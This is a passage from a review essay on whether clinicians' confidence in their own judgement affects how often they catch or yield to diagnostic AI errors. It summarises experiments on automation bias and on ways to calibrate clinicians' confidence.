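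Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence itself. He would say that if the scan shows a scar and the radiologist has read it properly, she has a good reason to believe in the scar that her track record doesn't capture. But a radiologist who has misread the scan will feel she has the same reason. If she argues that the AI must be wrong because this is obviously a scar, she is assuming the answer. She can avoid this by appealing to something that doesn't depend on the disputed reading, such as the fact that biopsies prove her right 99 times in 100 when she feels this sure about a scar.

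Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), accept that physicians would have at least a provisional duty to follow an AI that outperformed them. But they worry that a physician who follows an AI she doesn't understand can't explain the diagnosis to her patient, so the two can't weigh the reasons together. This can be a good argument for making AI more explicable, or for letting patients refuse its advice, but it doesn't make the physician's own diagnosis more likely to be right.

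In a 2022 paper on AI as a second opinion, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel offer a practical compromise in which a physician goes ahead if the AI agrees with her and asks another physician if it disagrees. How well this works depends on whether the two physicians struggle with the same cases. Suppose the clinician in the worked example asks an equally good colleague to settle every disagreement with the AI. Accuracy is about 96.5 per cent if both physicians are right 85 per cent of the time on every kind of case and make independent errors, but only about 95.3 per cent if the colleague finds the same 60 per cent of cases hard. The lower figure is barely better than always deferring to the AI, and reaching it would take a second physician's time in nearly a fifth of all cases.

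## Do clinicians who doubt themselves catch fewer AI errors?

A clinician can overrule a wrong AI only if she notices the mistake and trusts herself enough to act on it. She can therefore fail to correct an AI error in two ways. She may *yield*, giving up the right answer because the AI contradicts it and she doubts herself. Or she may *not look*, because the AI's answer reassures her and she never examines the case closely enough to form her own answer.

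Clinicians who doubt themselves should be more likely to defer to AI advice, but also more likely to look for further information. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, summarise earlier psychological research on how people monitor their own decisions. Confident people tend to act without seeking more information. Unsure people hesitate and look further, but they are also more likely to follow advice that conflicts with their own view.

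The two effects could nearly cancel out. Suppose a radiologist meets 100 AI errors, first when she is confident and later when she has come to doubt herself (all the figures are invented):

| | Confident | Doubting herself |
|---|---|---|
| Cases she examines closely | 50 | 80 |
| Cases where she first reaches the right answer | 40 | 64 |
| Cases where she keeps that answer against the AI | 36 | 32 |

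When the AI contradicts her correct answer, the clinician who doubts herself now keeps that answer only 50 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent. But she also looks more carefully, so she catches only four fewer errors than before. With slightly different figures, her self-doubt would have led her to catch more errors.

Researchers can tell whether clinicians yielded to the AI or didn't look by recording what the clinicians think before they see its answer, or by asking them to think aloud. Clinicians' confidence afterwards is also a clue, because those who yielded will probably feel uneasy about the result, while those who didn't look may feel sure of it.

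### Thinking aloud about lung scans

Jussupow and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Of the 47 novices in their main experiment, 26 were medical students with no clinical experience and 21 had six months to a year of it. Participants saw only a CT scan for the first patient. For the next two, they also saw a table of lung measurements and an AI's recommendation, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other.

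The researchers had made up the recommendations but told participants the AI was 90 per cent accurate. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so anyone who checked them carefully had a chance to catch the error.

Without a recommendation, 77 per cent of the novices made the right diagnosis. With a right recommendation 90 per cent did, and with a wrong one only 55 per cent. The recordings also revealed what participants thought before they noticed any conflict with the AI:

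| AI's recommendation | Right first impression | Wrong first impression | Right final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 42 | 8 of 42 | 38 of 42 |
| Wrong | 36 of 44 | 8 of 44 | 24 of 44 |

When the AI recommended the wrong diagnosis, 20 novices ended up with it. Eight novices had already chosen that diagnosis before the AI recommended it. If all eight kept it, the other 12 switched from the right diagnosis to the wrong one, which is a third of the novices whom the AI wrongly contradicted.

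Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from people yielding to the AI after forming their own first impressions. About a fifth of first impressions were wrong, whether or not the AI's recommendation was right. If the AI had strongly influenced these impressions, fewer should have been wrong when its recommendation was right. A few people did start from the AI's answer. One began by reading out its diagnosis of COPD, remarked that "the system made the decision", and accepted the diagnosis for a healthy patient.

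Only some of the participants who yielded to the AI did so out of self-doubt. One woman had correctly concluded that a patient had COPD when she saw that the AI disagreed. She compared the tool's accuracy with her own as a non-expert in the disease, and switched to its answer without looking at the scan again. A man in the same position kept looking, but only for a way to justify the AI's answer. He decided that the damage he could see was emphysema and not COPD, although emphysema can be a symptom of COPD.

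### Did the doubt come first?

Participants rated their confidence after each diagnosis. Jussupow and colleagues grouped the diagnoses by how people had reached them.

| What the participant did | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Read the data and found that the AI agreed | 3.47 |
| Disagreed with the AI and looked for a reason why it had gone wrong | 3.34 |
| Disagreed and weighed both answers against the data | 3.30 |
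| Disagreed and looked for evidence that the AI was right | 2.80 |
| Disagreed and rechecked only their own reasoning | 2.13 |
| Disagreed and followed the AI without checking the data | 1.81 |

The people who simply followed the AI were the least confident, as expected if self-doubt leads people to defer to it. But those who rechecked only their own reasoning were nearly as unsure, and they often rejected the AI's advice. Disagreement with the AI seems to have lowered people's confidence whether or not they followed its advice.

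The ratings can't show whether low confidence made participants defer to the AI, because participants gave them after deciding. Abandoning their own diagnosis for the AI's could have made them unsure. The recordings are better evidence, since some participants voiced doubts before they switched. However, the researchers partly used such remarks to decide who belonged in the group that followed the AI without checking, so that group was bound to contain people who doubted themselves.

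Participants also rated their own expertise, which is closer to diagnostic self-efficacy than confidence in a single case is. Those who answered the wrong-advice case correctly had rated themselves almost exactly the same as those who answered it incorrectly. The experiment found no sign that people with a low opinion of their ability were easier to mislead, but with only 44 participants it could have missed a moderate difference.

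Half of the people who followed the AI without checking said they would have liked to ask a human expert, which the experiment didn't allow. In a hospital, they might have taken their doubts to a colleague who could catch the error, which an overconfident doctor would not have done.

### Confidence and wrong suggestions

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital linked readers' confidence more directly to the AI errors they accepted. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from language models, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026). In one set-up, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions and was right in 76 per cent of cases. In the other, the older GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in only 27 per cent.

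More confident readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.80), as were more expert readers (odds ratio 0.54). For example, if a reader would otherwise accept 40 per cent of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 0.80 would lower that to about 35 per cent, and one of 0.54 to about 26 per cent.

Expertise seems to protect against AI errors better than confidence does, but the comparison depends on how the researchers measured each. The odds ratio for confidence might describe one step on a rating scale, while the ratio for expertise might compare specialists with beginners. AuntMinnie's report doesn't give the units.

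Differences in case difficulty could also explain the link between confidence and catching errors. A reader who recognises a tumour at once will feel sure of her diagnosis and easily see that the AI's is wrong. On a scan she finds baffling, she will feel unsure and have little reason to reject the AI's suggestion. If so, her confidence is a useful guide to when she can safely overrule the AI, but raising it on the baffling scan would not help her read it.

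Readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the AI's explanation was better (odds ratio 1.71), and less likely to reject a right one. In one case, the model mistook a growth on the lining of the lung for a different tumour. Its explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. They may have doubted themselves, or they may just have found the explanation convincing.

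### When outcomes contradict the AI

A clinician who has no opinion of her own can still catch an AI's error by watching what happens to her patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, to test whether physicians would do this. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half slightly sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

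The labels did not affect recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled slightly sensitive | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
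| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Second experiment: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment decisions made the AI's labels look accurate. At the rates in the table, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, only because more of them received the drug. A physician who compared only the number of recoveries would conclude that the labels worked. She could find the error only by comparing recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

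In the second experiment, the physicians had less excuse for overrating the drug. The average physician left about 19 of the patients labelled slightly sensitive untreated, and 13 of those would have recovered anyway. The physicians still rated the drug as moderately effective for that group.

This looks more like a failure to check than a decision to defer to the AI, although the physicians had all the results in front of them. They had no diagnosis of their own to abandon, and nothing in the task required them to doubt their own ability. Vinas and colleagues did not measure self-confidence. In the first experiment, they asked participants how reliable they thought the AI was, but the answers did not predict how participants used the drug.

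Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been sensible at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to follow established classifications. The physicians also did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. Members of the public made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task, so the pattern is not unique to doctors. No group worked without labels or with labels from a human expert, so the AI may not have had any special influence.

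### Bad advice for physicians trained in AI

If clinicians missed AI errors mainly because they didn't look for them, training them to check AI output should help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

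Physicians given the unchanged recommendations scored 85 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73 per cent for those given the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. The first group also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for the second.

The scores appear to cover all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the three with errors was about twice the overall gap. Only about 70 per cent of physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, but the average also includes those who didn't. The effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger still.

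The title attributes the result to automation bias, but the physicians' scores don't show how they came to accept the errors. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, a bigger gap in scores would count as a sign of stronger automation bias. But a physician who checks a wrong recommendation and reluctantly gives up her own correct diagnosis would widen the gap as much as one who copies it without thinking. Bad advice still misled these physicians despite their training, though the training may have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison.

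The trial also had no group without AI. Good recommendations led to better answers than flawed ones, but the physicians given flawed recommendations may have done no worse than they would have alone.

### Convincing explanations

Xuhai Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, on pictures of skin conditions. Some saw only an AI's diagnosis, while others also saw a language model's explanation or pictures of similar cases. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong AI diagnoses reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6 per cent when shown alone and by 21.1 per cent when shown with an explanation.

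The explanations also often made laypeople more confident, even when the AI was wrong. Doubt about their final answers would have made them less confident. These participants seem to have accepted the explanations as evidence and felt better informed.

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. Adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis didn't significantly change physicians' accuracy, but it did bring their confidence closer to their performance.

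In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that non-experts deferred even to wrong advice "while clinicians caught AI errors". However, Columbia DBMI reports that physicians who saw the AI's answer before forming their own were more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with an explanation.

The order in which physicians see the AI's answer probably doesn't change their confidence in their ability, but it does change whether they have an opinion to defend when they read it. Their greater deference when the answer comes first is therefore easier to explain by not examining the case themselves than by self-doubt. Jussupow and colleagues also found that people ignored the AI more often if they had seen the scan and measurements first. But when the advice was wrong, the 21 novices who worked in that order were not significantly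 more accurate than those who saw everything at once.

### Students who couldn't tell

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet started their main hospital placements to answer 25 multiple-choice questions with no AI explanations, correct ones or misleading ones. The misleading explanations often began with accurate statements, then drew the wrong conclusion from them. The commentary *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* calls this kind of help "authoritative-but-flawed".

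The misleading explanations made students significantly less accurate, and the correct ones didn't significantly help. Students who had read misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they could not have used their confidence to decide when to overrule the AI.

The students were barely able to catch errors. Those without explanations got 21 per cent of the questions right, about what they would get by guessing if each question had five options. Few of them can have had a correct answer to give up, so the experiment provides little evidence about yielding to an AI. It is a better model of a beginner who uses an AI before learning the subject.

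In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank the possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot and rank them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26.

Students in both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. The 26 whose rankings got worse had noticed that their view differed from the AI's and moved the wrong way. The researchers did not ask how confident the students were, so the students may have doubted themselves or just thought the chatbot had made a good point.

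### Why experience is a poor stand-in for confidence

Most researchers have recorded how experienced their participants were, and it is tempting to treat experience as a measure of confidence. Experienced clinicians do tend to resist wrong advice better. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the AI a good reputation, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

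| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, so a hospital that monitored only those cases would not discover that some radiologists were much worse at catching the AI's errors. Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI was wrong.

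Experience offered more protection in the eardrum study. Hedman and colleagues report that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians at all. Protection was weaker in *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study in which physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss wrong advice, though those with less expertise in the task failed more often. That study used only eight cases, and most of its participants were fairly inexperienced.

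In the lung experiment, experience was less consistently related to resisting wrong advice. With wrong advice, accuracy fell from 81 to 46 per cent among students, from 71 to 65 per cent among novices with some clinical experience, and from 83 to 67 per cent among 12 radiologists who had practised for nine years on average. The groups were small, and the radiologists weren't significantly more accurate than the novices. The radiologists relied less on the AI to form a first impression, but they also ignored correct advice more often.

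These results could reflect differences in skill rather than confidence. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may reject a wrong answer because she can see it is wrong. Song and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation, since expertise was still associated with accepting fewer wrong suggestions after they accounted for confidence. Concern for her reputation and years of false alarms, both described earlier, could also make her less willing to defer.

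Equally skilled clinicians can also differ in confidence, as men and women did in the eardrum study. Lower confidence could explain why female radiologists overrode the blood-clot AI less often than their male colleagues, but nobody measured those radiologists' confidence. Nobody established whether the women caught fewer of the AI's errors or only rejected fewer of its correct findings, either.

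The biggest problem with using experience as a stand-in for confidence is that experience can only increase. The worry is that an established radiologist will lose confidence after working with a better AI. If that happened over a year, a researcher who estimated her confidence from her experience would wrongly conclude that it had risen.

Confidence can also change much faster than experience. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, participants' confidence fell over just 40 recordings.

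### What an experiment on self-doubt would need

Wrong advice made people less accurate in most of these experiments. Low confidence was associated with deferring to the advice in the two that examined this link directly, one on lung disease and one on chest imaging. People can also be misled without becoming less confident. The GPs in Micocci and colleagues' skin study abandoned half of their correct diagnoses after bad advice while their confidence stayed about the same, and the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study often became more confident.

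None of these researchers lowered clinicians' confidence in themselves and then counted how many AI errors those clinicians caught. Low confidence could therefore make clinicians defer to the AI, deferring could lower their confidence, or hard cases could cause both.

One way to do it would be to use a misleading warm-up. Researchers could randomly assign radiologists to practise on easy scans or on very hard ones, and tell them truthfully how many they got right. Those with the hard scans should come away with a lower opinion of their ability, although the two groups are equally skilled. Everyone would then read the same new scans with an AI that was usually right, and the experiment would proceed as follows:

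1. Before the new scans, the radiologists estimate how many out of 100 they would read correctly alone. This shows whether the warm-up worked.
2. For half of the scans, they record a diagnosis and their confidence in it before the AI's answer appears. The researchers count how often they keep a right diagnosis when the AI is wrong, which measures yielding.
3. For the other half, the AI's answer is there from the start. The researchers record how long the radiologists look at each scan and where, which gives some idea of whether they are examining it for themselves.
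4. The researchers also count how often the radiologists reject right answers from the AI.
5. At the end, the researchers explain the warm-up, so that nobody goes back to work with a false impression of her ability.

If the radiologists who had practised on hard scans abandoned more correct diagnoses, self-doubt would be the likely cause. But the hard scans might also have tired them or made them more careful, so the researchers would need to check that both groups were equally accurate before seeing the AI's answers. If the doubters also spent longer on the scans that came with an AI answer, they might catch as many errors overall as the others. If they also accepted more of the AI's correct answers, they might make fewer mistakes in total despite catching fewer of the AI's.

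Such an experiment would need about 100 radiologists in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point drop in how often they kept a correct diagnosis. This assumes a standard deviation of 25 points between radiologists' rates, which is a guess. Song and colleagues had ten readers in total, and Jussupow and colleagues had 12 experienced radiologists.

The warm-up would cause a sudden, brief loss of confidence that people's own performance did not justify. A radiologist whose confidence wears away over several years has time to adapt, perhaps by checking more carefully or asking colleagues more often. She might also stop forming her own opinions, in which case she would have no correct diagnosis to abandon.

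## What keeps clinicians' confidence in line with their ability?

Clinicians need better-calibrated confidence, so that they feel sure in cases where they are usually right and unsure in cases where they are often wrong. Raising their confidence in every case would lead them to override the AI more often, including when it is correct. Researchers have tested several ways to improve calibration, mostly on small groups of doctors or on members of the public. Hospitals and medical schools have also adopted measures, but nobody appears to have checked how most of these affect clinicians' confidence in themselves.

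### Why higher confidence is the wrong target

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists usually kept their own answer whatever the AI advised. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86 per cent). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10 per cent). Across these disagreements they ended up with 626 right answers but would have had 1,384 if they had always deferred to the AI, so more confidence in their own judgement would probably have made their results worse.

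Hedman and colleagues point out that patients may trust a confident physician more and follow her advice more readily, but that too much confidence can stop her from noticing her own mistakes.

Training can also raise confidence a great deal. In *Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with virtual case-based training*, the average confidence score of 50 junior eye doctors rose from 3.12 to 4.78 after they trained with AI-driven simulations. Among another 50 who trained conventionally, it rose from 3.08 to 3.56. Whether the larger rise is an improvement depends on how often the doctors are right when they feel sure, and confidence scores don't measure that.

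*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a simple measure of calibration, the over–under index:

over–under index = average confidence − average accuracy

A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. But an index of zero doesn't rule out a serious problem. Suppose a radiologist is 90 per cent sure of her answers on 50 scans and 70 per cent sure on another 50, and gets 40 right in each group. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 80 per cent, so her index is zero. Yet she is no more accurate when she feels surer, so her confidence can't help her decide when to overrule the AI.

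Researchers can detect this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

For this radiologist, the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 10 percentage points.

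### Showing people how often they are right

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the expected calibration error to compare three ways of calibrating people's confidence. They recruited 241 members of the public online and gave them the same kind of income-guessing task that Li and colleagues used. Nobody had help from an AI at this stage. The table compares each method against no intervention.

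| Method | What participants did | Calibration | Accuracy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking the opposite | Named details that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they were wrong | Better | Better | Mentally demanding |
| Betting | Staked up to ten coins on each answer | No clear change | Better | Hard to use for serious decisions |
| Feedback | Practised on 20 cases and saw whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident | Better | Better | Takes time and needs cases with known answers |

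People who received no intervention were the worst calibrated, yet they judged their own confidence to be more appropriate than the thinking and feedback groups judged theirs. Clinicians may be equally poor at noticing when their confidence doesn't match their ability.

Ma and colleagues then tested feedback on 117 other people, who worked with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half had the feedback session first. Everyone answered each question before seeing the AI's answer and confidence level.

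The feedback group gave fewer wrong final answers when the AI was right, but not significantly fewer when the AI was wrong, so feedback didn't clearly help people catch AI errors. But the AI made only about five errors in 20 cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Better calibration also made people in the feedback group more likely than the others to settle disagreements with the AI by choosing whichever answer came with higher confidence, their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good indicator of whether it was right. But the feedback group made more errors than the others when the AI was hesitantly right or confidently wrong, as even a well-calibrated AI sometimes is.

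The feedback group had also practised on 20 extra cases with known answers, and was more accurate even before seeing the AI's advice. Some of the benefit may have come from this practice rather than from calibration. Li and colleagues' experiment provides some independent evidence that feedback helps, since the confidence of people who received it showed less lasting drift towards the AI's. But nobody appears to have run Ma and colleagues' test on clinicians.

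### Asking whether the AI deserves trust

Physicians might rely on an AI more sensibly if they asked, for each case, whether it was likely to be right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* with 20 physicians in Japan, most of them young. The physicians read 20 cases drawn from real patients, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses. Half of them also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the AI's list.

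The physicians who answered this question diagnosed 41.5 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 46 per cent for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The answers show why the question didn't help:

| | Physician thought the diagnosis was on the list | Physician thought it wasn't |
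|---|---|---|
| It was on the list (100 readings) | 87 | 13 |
| It wasn't (100 readings) | 64 | 36 |

The physicians trusted about three-quarters of the lists, though only half contained the correct diagnosis. Their diagnoses were more accurate when they judged the list correctly (54.5 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent when they misjudged it), but this doesn't show that judging the list helped, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can see whether it is on the list.

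The question gave the physicians nothing new to base their judgement on. Sakamoto and colleagues had not told them how accurate the AI was, but they plan to in a larger trial. They also want to warn physicians who trust the AI too much or too little, because such warnings helped people in a drone simulation. They suggest asking a more specific question too, such as which details don't fit the diagnosis. This resembles thinking the opposite, which worked for Ma and colleagues' participants. Sakamoto and colleagues measured physicians' trust in the AI, not their confidence in themselves.

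### Telling radiologists what to expect

Radiologists who know where an AI tends to fail can rely more on their own judgement there. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, 20 participants from seven Dutch hospitals, mostly experienced radiologists, took a tutorial on an AI that detects lung nodules. The tutorial used three scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules the AI had missed. Half the participants also answered questions about the AI and received feedback.

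Participants' scores on a test of what the AI could and couldn't do rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. Afterwards, reading seven scans, first alone and then with the AI, did not improve their scores further. A radiologist may therefore not learn an AI's weaknesses just by using it, though seven scans is very little experience.

The two versions of the tutorial led to similar use of the AI's advice and similar changes in confidence. Every participant took one of them, so the study can't show whether a tutorial is better than none. After seeing the AI's output, participants changed their confidence in their estimate of the cancer risk in 50 of 140 assessments, and it rose in 42 of these. Their advice on follow-up scans was right in 94 of the 140 assessments before they saw the output and in 100 afterwards.

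Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given flawed advice.

### Do explanations help?

The most encouraging result for explanations comes from Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and finally with the recommendations and heatmaps showing which parts of an image most influenced the AI. The sessions were at least a month apart. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

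| Error | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong recommendation shown before their own reading | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Gave up a right first reading for a wrong recommendation | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Heatmaps were associated with about half as many errors of both kinds. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps on their third and last reading of the same mammograms, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The researchers also altered the recommendations by hand. If the heatmaps still came from the AI's original analysis, they may have clashed with the altered recommendations and made them easier to detect. When an AI makes its own mistake, its heatmap may be consistent with that mistake.

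Other studies are less favourable. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave student and qualified radiographers heatmaps and an AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. This feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong. In the chest imaging study described earlier, Song and colleagues found that better explanations made readers more likely to accept the AI's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong.

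*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But it reports that clinicians sometimes relied on AI too much, particularly when they found its explanations very reassuring or were short of time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found that researchers seldom test explanations on the people who read the images. It calls for evidence that explanations improve decisions and don't just make the AI's output more persuasive.

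*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) discourages people from asking language models for their reasons at all. Many models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps resemble human reasoning but may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues argue that this resemblance leads people to credit the model with superior understanding and defer to it. They did not run an experiment to test this.

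Their objection is weaker when a clinician can check the explanation's claims. If the AI's text mentions an enlarged lymph node, she can look for one on the scan, whether or not it influenced the AI's answer. This may be why explanations help in some studies and mislead in others. A radiologist given a heatmap looks at the image again, but she may see no need to after reading a fluent paragraph.

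In the Dutch study, explanations lowered participants' trust in the AI by the end. Each explanation was a list of the nodule's features, written by two expert radiologists rather than the AI. Some participants who saw these lists had noticed that the AI gave similar-looking nodules different chances of being cancer. Their lower trust may have been justified, but it didn't significantly change how they used the AI's advice.

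### Answering before the AI does

Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists record their own impression of each scan before they see the AI's. Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, gives all doctors similar advice in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*: "Do the work first, consult AI second."

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer should give them an opinion to defend and stop them from taking credit for the AI's work. But the evidence that this reduces errors is weak. In the Milan study, wrong recommendations misled radiologists about equally often whether they appeared before or after the radiologists' own reading. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored no higher than those who saw it first. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* cautions that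 many claims about cognitive bias in AI-supported breast imaging are extrapolated from other settings.

The stronger argument for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer is that it shows how good they are without AI. Nobody appears to have tested whether doing this for months would protect their confidence in themselves.

### Practising without AI

AAMC reports that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months to show that the autopilot hasn't eroded their skills. Physician Robert Wachter suggests that medical AI could likewise test or coach its users from time to time.

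Clinicians may need practice without AI for reassurance as well as skill. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". This is his impression, not a measurement. Clinicians could also be uncomfortable because they miss a useful tool, without doubting their own judgement.

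Working without AI may not be enough. The Polish endoscopists still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and if AI caused their decline, that unaided work didn't prevent it. Old cases with known answers could provide the feedback the endoscopists lacked.

Suppose a department gives each radiologist 20 old scans a month to read without AI, and shows her the biopsy result after each answer. If she is right on 85 per cent of the 240 scans she reads in a year, she knows her unaided accuracy to within about five percentage points and can compare it with how sure she felt. No published test appears to show whether such a programme keeps the confidence of clinicians who use AI in line with their accuracy.

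### Keeping a record of disagreements

A clinician who has to decide whether to overrule the AI needs to know how often she has been right in similar disagreements. She could find out by recording her own answer and her confidence in it before she sees the AI's answer, then adding the true diagnosis once it is known. Pesapane and colleagues propose something similar for teaching radiologists, who would study cases where they and the AI disagreed.

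For the clinician from the earlier worked example, who was right 85 per cent of the time while the AI was right 95 per cent, a record of 1,000 cases would look roughly like this:

| How she felt about her first answer | Cases | Disagreements | She was right | AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 400 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Unsure | 600 | 161 | 23 | 138 |

The table shows when the clinician should override the AI. In disagreements where she felt sure, she was right in 20 of 24, so she should keep her answer. Where she felt unsure, she was right in only 23 of 161, so she should defer. The record already reflects any mistakes she and the AI share, so she doesn't have to assume that their errors are independent.

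The record also shows who is more accurate on each kind of case, and by how much, since only the disagreements separate them:

her accuracy − the AI's accuracy = (disagreements she won − disagreements the AI won) / all cases of that kind

When she feels sure, she is 4 percentage points more accurate than the AI [(20 − 4) / 400]. When she feels unsure, she is about 19 points less accurate [(23 − 138) / 600].

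A clinician needs a fair number of disagreements with the AI before she can trust the pattern in her record. If she was right in 20 out of 24, her true rate is probably between 64 and 93 per cent. If she was right in four out of five, it could be between about 38 and 96 per cent, and she couldn't yet be sure that overriding the AI was a good idea. If she divides her record by type of tumour as well as by how sure she felt, each group will soon be about that small. Colleagues could pool their records, but their average may not fit her.

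A clinician's record can also mislead her if she learns the correct diagnosis in only some cases. When she accepts a shadow the AI has marked, a biopsy settles the matter, but nobody takes one when she dismisses it, so she may never find out that she was wrong. A department could reduce this bias by asking a panel of experts to review a random sample of disagreements, including those where her decision stood. It would also have to start a new record whenever the vendor updates the AI.

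A list containing only disagreements could cause unwarranted self-doubt. The clinician above was right in 43 of 185 disagreements, or 23 per cent, and might conclude that she is a poor diagnostician. Her department should therefore show her unaided accuracy of 85 per cent next to the list. The department should also decide who may see the record, because a clinician who expects a patient's lawyer to read it might stop saying honestly how sure she was. Nobody appears to have tested whether keeping such a record helps clinicians decide when to override the AI or changes their confidence in themselves.

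### What hospitals and medical schools have adopted

Medical schools have mostly tried to make students think before they turn to AI. A University of Missouri committee reworked the curriculum to include AI while preserving critical thinking, according to the AAMC. Students there might have to work out which parts of an AI's output are accurate and which are made up. At George Washington University, Rohini Ganjoo sometimes has her students solve problems with their laptops closed. In written guidance, Youngjin Cho of the University of Georgia tells students to use their brain first and check AI second.

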